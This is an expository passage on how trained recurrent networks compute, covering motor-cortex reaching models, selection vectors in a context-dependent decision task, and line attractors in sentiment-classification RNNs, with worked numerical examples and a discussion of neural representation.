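Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, asked what dynamics a recurrent network would develop if it were trained to produce the muscle activity. They trained networks of 300 units on recordings from two monkeys that each made 27 kinds of reach. Six inputs specified the reach, and a seventh was a signal to hold still. When these inputs switched off, the network had to reproduce the activity recorded over time at seven or eight muscle sites.

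The six inputs came from the monkeys' neural activity as they prepared to reach, which avoided having to guess how the brain specifies a reach. The training did not use neural recordings from the movement itself.

Some networks were trained only to reproduce muscle activity. Others were also penalised for large input and output weights, high firing rates and complicated dynamics. The penalty on complicated dynamics applied to the part of the Jacobian that comes from the recurrent weights. It encouraged small displacements of the network's state to decay within a unit's own time constant of 50 milliseconds, unless the task needed them to last longer. Both kinds of network reproduced muscle activity equally well, with errors of 7 per cent for one monkey and 3 per cent for the other.

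The networks trained with and without penalties had very different internal dynamics. Sussillo and colleagues searched for fixed points using the method from the three-bit memory study. With the inputs off, most of the penalised networks had a single fixed point, and the rest had a tight cluster of two or three. The network's state moved toward this point at the start of every reach and then rotated around it. The networks without penalties had a very large number of approximate fixed points.

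For one of the monkeys, jPCA gave these results:

| | Motor cortex | Network with penalties | Network without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of a pure rotation (R²) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Three main frequencies (turns per second) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |

The researchers also looked for patterns of activity that the networks shared with motor cortex. Over the ten best-matched patterns, the average correlation was 0.74 for the penalised network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for the other models, which included the network without penalties, two models with tuned neurons, and an untrained network. The untrained network received the same inputs, so the inputs alone cannot explain the higher correlation.

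The penalties seem to matter more than accuracy for making the network resemble motor cortex. In a separate set of simulations, the error in the muscle activity fell quickly and then rose very slightly over the second half of training, while the resemblance kept increasing as the dynamics became simpler. The simpler networks were also more robust to noisy inputs and random changes to their weights, which might be one reason for a brain to use similar dynamics.

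The penalty on complicated dynamics makes it less surprising that the networks developed a simple, nearly linear solution. But the penalty did not specify the frequencies, which were close to those in the recordings.

### Neurons that fire in sequence

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* that rotations reveal little about how motor cortex works. They reanalysed 218 of Churchland and colleagues' recordings and sorted the neurons by when they fired most. The neurons peaked one after another, in roughly the same order for every reach.

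Such a sequence is enough to produce a rotation. If one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle. Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons that each fired in a single burst, one millisecond after the previous neuron. Burst sizes were random for each reach, so the neurons were not tuned to direction.

At first, jPCA found only noise, because the wave was almost the same for every reach and the method subtracts whatever all the reaches have in common. The researchers then made the wave start 150 milliseconds later for half of the reaches, and jPCA found circles. It found none when all the neurons fired at the same time, even if the firing started later for some reaches than for others.

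The delay weakens the comparison with the original experiment. Churchland and colleagues aligned their recordings on the start of movement and analysed only 200 milliseconds, so a difference of 150 milliseconds between reaches would be very large. But Lebedev and colleagues are right that a rotation doesn't show what caused it. In the equation r′ = f(r) + u, the pattern could come from f, if the neurons drive each other in sequence, or from u, if another part of the brain drives them one after another.

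Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, had already found that neurons tuned to velocity can produce rotations if some of them lead or lag the movement more than others. They proposed a further control that shuffles which response belongs to which reach, separately for each neuron, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. Rotations that survive this shuffling do not depend on how the population responds to each particular reach. The rotations of the velocity-tuned model did not particularly depend on this, and Michaels and colleagues concluded that a dynamical system explains the recordings better.

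Lebedev and colleagues replied that shuffling can make the responses to different reaches so similar that jPCA fails, even though the neurons still fire in sequence. The rotations might therefore disappear after shuffling because of a weakness in the method. To demonstrate this, they shuffled the real recordings. The rotations disappeared, but came back when the researchers delayed the activity by 100 milliseconds for half of the reaches.

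This criticism does not restore the older view, because the simulated neurons that produced circles did not encode direction or velocity. It counts against using rotations as evidence for either side. The finding about fast and slow reaches still counts against simple velocity tuning, but a fixed firing sequence driven from elsewhere could explain it as well as a pattern generator could.

### Later evidence from other movements and areas

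*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, a 2024 paper, proposes that the firing sequence comes from a wave of activity spreading across the cortex. It also lists studies that have applied jPCA beyond motor cortex, including to visual and prefrontal areas. If rotations are common in areas that do not control muscles, finding them in motor cortex is weaker evidence that they generate movement.

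These dynamics are not present in every movement either. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, used several methods to look for similar dynamics while monkeys grasped objects, and did not find them. Motor cortex may generate reaches mostly by itself but depend more on input during grasping.

Other work supports the comparison with trained networks without relying on rotations. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* compared motor cortex recordings with muscle activity and with networks trained to generate that muscle activity at different speeds. The paths traced by the neural population's state were organised like those of the networks and unlike those of the muscles, as expected if much of the cortical activity serves to produce muscle activity rather than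 to mirror it.

*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, reports that the dynamical view "now permeates systems neuroscience" and guides theories of memory and decision-making as well as movement. The review attributes recent progress to starting from populations of neurons instead of single neurons, but populations can also represent things.

### Favela's case against representations

The philosopher Luis Favela draws a stronger conclusion, extending van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis from cognitive agents to the neural systems inside them. He calls the return of dynamical methods to neuroscience a renaissance, because Hodgkin and Huxley had used differential equations to explain the nerve impulse in 1952. His main example is the study by Churchland and colleagues. On his reading, motor cortex generates patterns that drive the body, and we can explain how it does this without saying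 that it represents the movement.

He gives two main reasons. One is that the movements came from the system's regular dynamics, starting from preparatory states that he describes as statistically the same. But Churchland and colleagues found that the starting states differed across reaches, and that these differences set the size and phase of an otherwise similar rotation. Without these differences, the same dynamics would produce the same reach every time.

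Favela's other reason is that the rotation in state space does not depict the path of the arm. This is true and a useful warning against reading the plots as pictures of movement. But a representation need not resemble what it represents; a barcode, for example, stands for a product without looking like it.

Favela concludes that representations are not always necessary in neuroscience, not that they should be eliminated from it. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but even for reaching it depends on whether the prepared state counts as a representation.

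### Whether the prepared state stands in for the reach

In Sussillo and colleagues' network, the inputs that specify the reach switch off when the movement begins. From then on, the weights and input are the same for all 27 reaches, so the network's state alone determines which muscle activity follows. The state therefore carries information about the reach that is no longer in the input, as the basins did in the food network.

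One can even divide the prepared state into features. In the two-dimensional rotation, suppose the state starts at (a, b) and a muscle follows x₁. The muscle's activity is then

x₁(t) = a cos ωt − b sin ωt

Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.1 cos ωt to the muscle's activity, whatever the value of b. So a and b are features with separate, predictable effects on the coming movement. This works because the rotation is linear, and the penalised network is approximately linear near its fixed point. The features and the rotation describe the same mathematics, but predicting what each feature will do requires knowing the rotation.

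A critic could answer that a raised pendulum fits much the same description. Its height and speed at release determine its swing, but nobody says that they represent the swing. Ramsey would probably call the prepared state a causal mediator. Computers can decode movements from motor cortex, but this does not answer the objection. According to *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, simple linear decoders work reliably even though single neurons respond in very different ways. Their success shows that researchers can extract the information, but it doesn't show that the brain uses it in the same form.

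Unlike the pendulum, the network can get the reach wrong. Training shaped it so that the state prepared for each instruction would lead to the muscle activity recorded for that reach. If noise moves the state to the starting point of another reach, the network produces the wrong movement for the instruction. On Bechtel's account, in which a state's function comes from whatever selected it, this is enough for the prepared state to represent the coming muscle activity. The prepared state also meets the middle definition used here, though less clearly than a stored memory does, because the network uses it only by letting it evolve over time.

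Sussillo and colleagues similarly say that hand position, velocity and speed are not "truly represented" in the network, even though some units follow them closely, but that it does contain "an implicit representation" of the upcoming muscle activity. They warn against explaining each neuron as a representation of something meaningful, because a network that generates patterns needs some activity only to keep the dynamics going. For example, an oscillator that outputs a sine wave also needs a cosine. Their dynamical account therefore replaces the claim that each neuron encodes a movement variable, but keeps a representation at the population level.

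Ward's standard, which requires different behaviours that lead to the same outcome, is harder for the network to meet. The main version of the network receives no feedback from an arm, so each prepared state produces one pattern of muscle activity, which the network cannot adjust if something obstructs the movement.

A monkey can correct its movement when its arm is pushed. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, a 2021 study, reports rotations during such corrections in motor cortex and also in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Feedback from the movement cannot explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of activity in a prepared reach, because the hand has not yet moved, but it could affect everything after that. If a push during a reach leads the monkey to use different muscles to get to the same target, then some state in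 its nervous system has to differ from one target to another and guide the correction. That state would be a better candidate for a representation of the target than anything in the trained network.

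## A network that selects which evidence to add up

The network that produced reaching movements received its instructions before each movement and almost no input afterwards. In many decisions, however, evidence keeps arriving, only some of it is relevant, and what counts as relevant can change. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a decision of this kind in monkeys and then trained a recurrent network to make it. The network received both relevant and irrelevant evidence but added up only the relevant evidence.

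### Moving dots and a cue

Two macaques, A and F, watched a display of coloured dots for three quarters of a second. Some dots moved together to the left or right while the others moved at random, and each dot was either red or green. A cue at the centre of the screen indicated whether the monkey should judge the main direction of motion or the main colour. After a delay, the monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. Motion and colour varied independently, so the same display could require opposite answers under the two cues.

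The researchers also varied how strong the evidence was. For monkey A, the share of dots moving together averaged 5, 15 or 50 per cent. Both monkeys learned the task. Their choices depended strongly on whichever feature was cued, motion or colour, and only weakly on the other.

Mante and colleagues made 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 of small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select and control eye movements. They made most recordings in separate sessions and combined the average responses into one population. Most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the coming choice, so a single neuron's activity was not very informative by itself.

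The researchers therefore looked for directions in the population's state space. They kept the 12 patterns of activity that accounted for the most variation and used regression to find four perpendicular axes within the space of those patterns, one each for choice, motion, colour and cue. Each axis was thus labelled with its content from the start.

### Irrelevant evidence reaches prefrontal cortex

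While the dots were on the screen, the population's state moved gradually along the choice axis toward the answer the monkey was about to give, and it stayed there after the dots disappeared. Motion also pushed the state along the motion axis, and colour pushed it along the colour axis, with stronger evidence pushing it further. These displacements had faded by the time the dots disappeared.

The recordings from monkey A do not fit early gating, a standard explanation of attention in which the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the area that makes the decision. Strong motion under the colour cue pushed the state further along the motion axis than medium motion did under the motion cue. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the medium motion had a large one.

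Mante and colleagues found that all three axes pointed in nearly the same directions under both cues. This counts against two other explanations. When motion is relevant, the cue might rotate the motion input toward the choice axis, or the choice axis toward the motion input. Either rotation would make relevant evidence, but not irrelevant evidence, point along the choice axis.

In monkey F, the results for motion were similar. The colour results were less clear because the activity colour produced closely resembled the activity for a choice, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early gating of colour.

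### A line of slow points for each cue

The trained network had two noisy inputs, one for motion and one for colour, and two more that indicated the cue. Every unit received all four. At the end of each trial, the network had to output +1 or −1, depending on whether the relevant input was positive or negative on average. The cue did not change the strength of the motion and colour inputs, so the network could not solve the task by early gating. Its success shows that early gating is unnecessary for the task, but brains may still use it.

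To find out how the network worked, the researchers turned off the motion and colour inputs, left the cue on, and searched for fixed points. Under each cue they found a row of fixed points that formed an approximate line attractor, with a true attractor at each end, one for each possible answer. The lines for the two cues lay in different parts of state space and never existed at the same time, because switching the cue changes the dynamics throughout state space.

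At each point along a line, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the others were strongly negative. Such a line can hold a running total, but this does not explain how the network excluded irrelevant evidence from the total.

Mante and colleagues investigated this by placing the network at one of the slow points and giving it a brief pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line under either cue. As the state then relaxed back to the line, it moved further in the same direction under the motion cue but returned to roughly where it had started under the colour cue.

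### The selection vector

A matrix has right and left eigenvectors. A right eigenvector, the usual kind, is a direction v that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. For the network's Jacobian J, this means Jv = λv, and the right eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 points along the line attractor.

A left eigenvector s multiplies the matrix J from the left. If its eigenvalue is 0, then sJ = 0. After a pulse, a small displacement x changes at the rate Jx, so s·x changes at the rate sJx, which is zero. The state can move a long way as it relaxes, but s·x stays the same.

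If s is scaled so that s·v = 1, a pulse that displaces the state by d leaves it a distance s·d along the line once everything else has decayed. Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. An input at right angles to s has no lasting effect, even if it initially pushes the state along the line.

If the Jacobian were symmetric, its left and right eigenvectors would be the same, and the selection vector would point along the line. The initial push along the line would then determine the lasting effect. The mechanism therefore depends on asymmetry, which recurrent networks usually have because one unit's effect on a second need not equal the second's effect on the first.

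An example with two dimensions shows how this works. Let the line attractor point along (1, 0) under both cues. A motion pulse displaces the state by (0.2, 0.8), and a colour pulse displaces it by (0.5, −0.5). Suppose that the Jacobian has these rows:

- Under the motion cue, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The selection vector is (1, 1).
- Under the colour cue, (0, −0.25) and (0, −1). The selection vector is (1, −0.25).

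Multiplying each selection vector by each pulse gives the final positions:

| Pulse | Cue | Position along the line just after the pulse | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Motion | Colour | 0.2 | 0 |
| Colour | Motion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | Colour | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The Jacobians show how the state gets there. Under both cues, the second coordinate pushes the first as it decays to zero, with a strength of 1 under the motion cue and −0.25 under the colour cue. The motion pulse starts with a second coordinate of 0.8, which eventually adds 0.8 to the first coordinate under the motion cue and subtracts 0.2 from it under the colour cue.

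Suppose that motion favours one answer and colour favours the other. The combined displacement is (0.2, 0.8) − (0.5, −0.5) = (−0.3, 1.3). From this point the state goes to 1.0 under the motion cue and −0.625 under the colour cue. The same evidence leads to opposite answers, and under the motion cue the state starts on the side of the wrong answer.

With continuous evidence, s·x grows at the rate s·u, where u is the input, so s·x is an exact running total of the relevant evidence. Under the colour cue, motion evidence is irrelevant, and it enters the network without accumulating. A steady motion input of (0.2, 0.8) holds the state at (0.2, 0.8) while it lasts, and the state returns to zero when the input stops.

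On the dynamical account, if the output depends on position along the line, then an answer read immediately after a motion pulse under the colour cue should be biased toward the motion. The bias should disappear if the network has time to settle. Neither prediction follows from the simpler description that the network ignores motion under the colour cue.

The linear approximation matched the trained network's responses to pulses well. The selection vectors at different points on a line pointed in nearly the same direction, aligned with the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one. If their direction had varied along the line, the network might have selected evidence correctly at the start of a trial but not after the total had grown.

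The network's state stayed off the line for as long as the inputs lasted, but the bulges in the monkeys' neural trajectories faded while the dots were still on. Mante and colleagues suggest that this is because the inputs to prefrontal cortex weaken once the monkey has decided. Later, in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) also found that prefrontal cortex carries both relevant and irrelevant evidence. However, they reported that early linear accumulation gives way to rotation, which a line attractor alone does not predict.

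### How one set of weights gives two selection vectors

The network's weights are the same under both cues, but its Jacobian differs because the Jacobian also depends on the slope of each unit's squashing function. A unit near zero activity has a slope close to 1. If the cue pushes the unit onto the flat part of the function, its slope falls to nearly 0, and small changes in its activity barely affect other units. A linear network has the same slopes everywhere, so a cue could not change its selection vector.

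Two units are not enough for the example above if each coordinate is the activity of one unit. The effect of the second unit on the first would have to change from 1 to −0.25, and a slope between 0 and 1 cannot change a weight's sign. Three units are enough if units 2 and 3 both carry the second coordinate and act on unit 1 with weights of 1 and −0.25, respectively. Unit 1 also excites itself with a weight of 1, and there are no other connections. The motion pulse is now (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) and the colour pulse is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

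Suppose the motion cue flattens unit 3, the colour cue flattens unit 2, and a constant input to unit 1 cancels the flattened unit's steady output. The selection vector is then (1, 1, 0) under the motion cue and (1, 0, −0.25) under the colour cue. The four final positions are the same as before.

The weight matrix of this small network has rank one, which means that it can be written as

W = m nᵀ

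where m and n are lists with one number per unit. The network combines the units' firing rates into one sum, weighted by n, and sends that sum back to the units in proportions given by m. Here n is (1, 1, −0.25) and m is (1, 0, 0). In any rank-one network with a line attractor, the line points along m, and the selection vector has the entries

s_j = n_j × (slope of unit j)

So the cue can change the selection vector by changing the slopes, while the line keeps its direction, much as Mante and colleagues found in their network.

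Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, tested whether this also describes networks trained without any limit on rank. They fitted low-rank networks to reproduce the activity of each unit in such networks on the cue task. Rank one was enough, and the fitted networks also performed the task when given the original output weights. Keeping only the largest components of the original weight matrix required a rank of four or five for comparable accuracy.

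According to Valente and colleagues, earlier work by Dubreuil and colleagues found that networks trained with low-rank weights select evidence using two populations of units whose slopes change with the cue. Valente and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the fitted network. One cue raised the slopes in the first population and lowered them in the second, and the other cue did the opposite.

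They then tested this explanation on the original network. Silencing either population in the fitted network impaired performance under only one cue, and silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect. In the three-unit network, freezing unit 2 at its resting output likewise affects only one cue. The selection vector stays the same under the colour cue but becomes (1, 0, 0) under the motion cue, so a colour pulse then counts for 0.5 and a motion pulse for only 0.2.

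The populations were not apparent in the original network's weights, so someone who started from the wiring would probably have missed them, even though they have clear functions and silencing them has specific effects. In this case, the dynamical analysis helped the researchers find a circuit.

Valente and colleagues also fitted low-rank networks to Mante and colleagues' monkey recordings. In conditions left out of the fitting, a rank-one network accounted for 66 per cent of the variation for monkey A and 57 per cent for monkey F. Most units (570 of 727 for monkey A and 389 of 574 for monkey F) had small weights, and removing them from the fitted network barely affected its performance. This might mean that a minority of neurons makes the decision, but nobody tested this by silencing neurons in the monkeys. The fit also assumed that the choice arises within the recorded area.

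### Whether the dynamics determine the wiring

Different wiring can produce the same dynamics. In the three-unit network, unit 2 could be replaced with two copies that receive the same inputs and have outgoing weights of 3 and −2. These weights add up to 1, so the network would respond to every pulse as before. But its wiring diagram would show strong excitation and strong inhibition where there was one moderate connection.

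Valente and colleagues measured this ambiguity using networks whose weights they knew. For the cue task, they trained a rank-one network of 512 units and fitted a second network to its activity. The correlation between the fitted and true weights was only 0.57. It was 0.99 when they compared only the part of the weights that affects the low-dimensional dynamics, which they call the effective connectivity. On a task that involved comparing two stimuli across a delay, the correlation between the effective connectivities was only 0.63, even though the fit to the activity was closer than on the cue task.

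Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, found that much of the wiring in ordinary trained networks is irrelevant to the task. They trained networks of 100 units on the cue task. When they rebuilt one network's weights from its largest components, they needed 88 to restore its performance.

They then looked for the components that mattered most to the dynamics. At many states along the network's usual paths, they calculated which direction in the weights would most change the next step if removed. They combined the results into what they call operative dimensions, and about 15 of these were enough. Choosing the states at random worked much worse, so the method depends on knowing where the network's activity goes.

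One example shows why a component's size is a poor guide to its importance. A network rebuilt from its 60 largest components gave the right answers in two conditions, but adding the 61st made it give the same answer in both. The extra component slightly changed the flow near the start of the trial, which sent the state to the wrong end, and nothing later in the path corrected it.

So the low-dimensional dynamics leave the wiring partly undetermined, but experiments can narrow it down. Freezing one of the two copies of unit 2 would drastically change the response to a motion pulse, whereas the original network has no such unit. Valente and colleagues predicted the effects of silencing from the populations they found, so those populations are better supported than a wiring diagram fitted to undisturbed activity.

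### Changing the input instead of the selection vector

The monkeys' recordings also leave some doubt about whether the cue changes the recurrent dynamics. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two kinds of linear model to recordings from prefrontal cortex and found that they fitted equally well. In one, the cue changed the recurrent dynamics, while in the other it slightly changed the inputs and the recurrent dynamics stayed the same.

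The mathematics of the selection vector shows how both can work. Let an input displace the state by i₁ under one cue and i₂ under the other, and let the selection vectors be s₁ and s₂. The cue changes the input's lasting effect by

s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = Δs·ī + s̄·Δi

where Δ means the difference between the two cues and a bar means their average. The term Δs·ī comes from changing the selection vector, and s̄·Δi comes from changing the input.

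In the two-dimensional example, the cue changes only the selection vector. Suppose instead the selection vector is always (1, 1), but the colour cue changes the motion input from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.2, −0.2). Motion again has a lasting effect of 1.0 under the motion cue and 0 under the colour cue. The input still pushes the state 0.2 along the line under both cues, so measuring that push would not reveal the change in the input.

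In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues use the term s̄·Δi to point out that an input can change a lot without that change causing the selection. The change contributes to selection only to the extent that it lines up with the average selection vector. If the cue changed the motion input from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), for instance, the lasting effect would still be 1.0.

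This weakens the conclusion one can draw from the case against early gating. Pagan and colleagues say that early gating fits neither their data nor Mante and colleagues', but that both datasets are compatible with the cue changing the inputs in other ways. They add that some studies support early gating and that the question is still open. They also report that individual animals solve a task of this kind differently, so there may be no single mechanism to find.

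In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel give another explanation, that the network inhibits the irrelevant input. If so, the response to irrelevant evidence should be weaker. Under the pure selection-vector mechanism, it can stay just as strong, because the later relaxation removes its effect on the choice. Mante and colleagues found somewhat weaker responses to irrelevant evidence in their monkeys, but thought the reduction was too small to explain the behaviour. Inhibition could still contribute, because the two mechanisms can operate together.

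All these mechanisms fit the description "the network selects the relevant evidence and adds it up", so the description does not distinguish between them. They differ in their dynamics and wiring, and in what would happen if an experimenter gave the network a pulse and read its output early, or silenced one group of units.

### Movement through a space of representations

Van Gelder presented dynamics as a way to do without representations, but some neuroscientists and philosophers treat movement through state space as computation over representations. On this view, sometimes called Hopfieldian after the physicist John Hopfield, the possible activity states of a neural population form a space whose regions represent things, and thinking consists of moving within such spaces or transforming one into another. Supporters of the rival Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles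 Sherrington, explain cognition by tracing signals from neuron to neuron, as he did for reflexes. Mante and colleagues' results are a natural example of the Hopfieldian view because their explanation relies on directions in state space that exist only for the population, not for single neurons.

A strict version of the Hopfieldian view requires that a representation can be right or wrong and can occur without its usual cause. The position of the monkey's neural activity on the choice axis fits this standard well, because it persists after the dots disappear, guides the eye movement, and can favour the wrong target.

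The momentary evidence on the motion axis is a weaker candidate. It fades before the dots disappear, and the recordings do not show it occurring without them. It may sometimes be wrong, because on trials where the monkey chose the wrong target, this activity pointed toward that target, against the overall motion of the dots. But Mante and colleagues examined these errors only for the weakest evidence, and when so few dots move together, the random ones may briefly favour the wrong direction. The activity could then have been an accurate record of what was on the screen.

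Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, agrees that the population represents the task but argues that its representations do not belong to separate parts. He opposes the view that each content has its own part of the brain and that these parts interact in the steps of an algorithm. The philosopher Nicholas Shea had interpreted Mante and colleagues' results in this way. He took one internal state to represent the cue and another to represent motion and colour, with the system transforming them into a representation of the choice.

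Burnston replies that this division is arbitrary. Nearly every neuron responds to several task variables, so the population's activity doesn't determine whether motion and colour share a state or have separate ones, or whether the cue belongs with them. He also finds no separate stages, because the population always has some position on every axis. He proposes that a neural system has distinct content-bearing states for several variables if each variable has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics and those effects lead the system to perform its task. These states can involve exactly the same neurons.

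The populations that Valente and colleagues found complicate this argument. They are separate groups of units with different roles, which we would not expect from Burnston's emphasis on the whole population. But the groups differ in the cue under which each one matters. Neither is simply the part that represents motion or the part that represents colour, so they do not support Shea's division.

Burnston's definition makes dynamics the evidence for representation, which almost automatically rules out the claim that dynamical explanations replace representations in this network. The definition is too generous by Ramsey's standard, because the rods in his imaginary car would also satisfy it. Burnston claims only a limited realism, because the states he describes are so closely tied to events in the environment.

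Irrelevant evidence is a harder case for him. Under the colour cue, motion displaces the network's state in a distinct way, and a researcher can read the direction of motion from that displacement. But the network's dynamics then undo its effect on the choice. By the middle definition used here, which requires the system to use a state as a stand-in, this activity is a feature but probably not a representation. Under the motion cue, the same displacement has a lasting effect on the answer, so it is a much better candidate for a representation. Whether the displacement represents motion therefore depends on the selection vector, which can't be determined from the motion axis alone.

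## Networks that judge the sentiment of reviews

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a review is positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on this task keep a running total of positive and negative words along a line attractor. This is much like how the network in the cue task added up a stream of numbers.

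### Three sets of reviews and four kinds of network

The researchers trained a simple recurrent network and three kinds of gated network, including the LSTM and the GRU, on each of three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Each network reads a text one word at a time. After the last word, its output weights convert its state into a score, and a score above zero classifies the text as positive.

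Their main example is an LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews. Its individual units are hard to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its state over 1,000 test reviews. The states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more dimensions. When the input stopped, the trained network's state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A search for fixed points found about 500 slow points along a curve that ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights.

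Nearly all the other combinations of network and dataset gave the same result. One exception was the simple network trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation.

### Position as a running total

These networks compute each new state directly, so every step multiplies a small displacement by its eigenvalue. A displacement persists if the eigenvalue is 1, rather than 0 as in the continuous-time networks. Near a slow point, a word that comes k words before the end changes the final state by about

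λᵏ (s·d) v

- d is the displacement that the word causes immediately.
- s is the selection vector, which determines how much of d lasts.
- v is the direction of the line.
- λ is the eigenvalue along the line, which is slightly below 1.

The formula leaves out effects that fade faster. The number s·d is the word's lasting effect on the state's position along the line. In the trained networks, positive words moved the state one way, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

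Take the invented review "Great food, friendly staff, mediocre dessert", with invented pushes:

| Word | Push | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Great | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| food | 0 | 1.0 |
| friendly | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| staff | 0 | 1.6 |
| mediocre | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| dessert | 0 | 0.7 |

The final position is above zero, so the network calls the review positive.

The total slowly fades because λ is below 1. Its time constant, 1/|ln λ|, is the number of words after which about 37 per cent of a push remains. For the LSTM, the longest time constant was about 1,000 words and the next two were about 100, while the average Yelp review had about 175 words. After 175 words, a push keeps 84 per cent of its size with a time constant of 1,000 words, but only 17 per cent with a time constant of 100.

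Even slow fading can change a close verdict. Suppose a 175-word review begins with "great" (+1), ends with "mediocre" (−0.9), and has only neutral words between them. By the end, the push from "great" has shrunk to 0.84, so the total is −0.06 and the verdict is negative. With the two words swapped, the total is +0.24 and the verdict is positive. Without fading, the total would be +0.1 in either order.

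### How well the linear account reproduces the network

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM with its linear approximation at the nearest slow point. Over a single step, the two differed by about 10 per cent of the size of the state. This measure is lenient, because an error that is a small fraction of the state can still be large compared with the change that one word makes.

Over many steps, the linearised network's errors accumulated and its path diverged from the LSTM's, so it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, which suggests that the accumulated errors, rather than the difficulty of the task for a linear system, explain the approximation's failure. The line attractor explains the network's general strategy but is not a working substitute for it.

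A bag-of-words classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, ignoring word order. On Yelp it scored 93.4 per cent, against 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU. On IMDB it beat all four networks in the study. Most of the task can therefore be done by adding up word weights, but on Yelp the gated networks had learned something beyond that.

### Words that change the next words

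The linear account treats each word's effect as independent of the other words and adds these effects together, so "not" cannot lower the score before "good" and raise it before "bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) investigated how networks make a word's effect depend on its context. When they shuffled the words of each review, the accuracy of a GRU trained on Yelp reviews fell by about 4 percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

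The first network was a GRU trained on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. Both words pushed the network's state off the line, "extremely" for one step and "not" for four. During those steps, the network responded differently to the words it read.

To find the words that act this way in real reviews, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to its next input. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning".

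The displacements lay almost entirely in a plane, with negating words on one side and emphasising words on the other. They faded with average time constants of 2.6 words along one axis of the plane and 4.3 along the other. The displacements for "zero" and "five" lay only along the faster axis, which makes sense if these words mainly modify the word "stars" right after them.

Some invented numbers show how the fading matters. Suppose "good" normally pushes the state by +1, and "not" changes that push by −1.6 at first, with a time constant of 4.3 words. The change shrinks to 79 per cent of its size with each word in between:

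| Phrase | Words in between | Push from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0 | −0.6 |
| not a good | 1 | −0.27 |
| not call the food here good | 4 | +0.37 |

With these numbers, the network would misread the last phrase. Saying that it "understands negation" would not lead anyone to expect that mistake.

The plane was easy to miss because the state spends little time far from the line. Analysts usually plot the two directions with the most variation, which do not show these displacements from the line. To test whether the displacements mattered, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the state at every step. The network still added up positive and negative words, but it no longer responded to context, and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

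The network also gives extra weight to the beginnings and ends of reviews. Its starting state lies off the line, on the emphasising side, so the first words count for more. The last words count for more because an opinion word's effect on the score starts large and shrinks to a steady level over about 50 words. Both effects are small. Removing the starting emphasis lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and removing the end emphasis by adding 50 blank inputs after each review lowered it by 0.05 points.

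The researchers then used what they had learned to improve the bag-of-words classifier. They let some words temporarily change the weights of later words, and gave the start and end of a review their own effects. On Yelp, these changes raised accuracy from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84 per cent. The improved classifier combines the two kinds of explanation, since it has a weight for each word's contribution and a time constant for how long each modifier's effect lasts.

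The simple recurrent network had no clear plane of this kind and did not handle context. It could in principle use the same mechanism, so the researchers suspect it was too hard to train.

### From a line to a simplex

Sorting news stories into topics involves more than two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that a network sorting texts into N separate classes usually keeps its totals on an attractor with N − 1 dimensions. The attractor's shape, called a simplex, is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

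The number of dimensions is one less than the number of classes because only the differences between the scores matter. Suppose a story has scores of 3 for sport, 1 for business and 0 for politics. Adding 2 to each score doesn't change the probabilities the network assigns to the topics, so it needs to track only two numbers.

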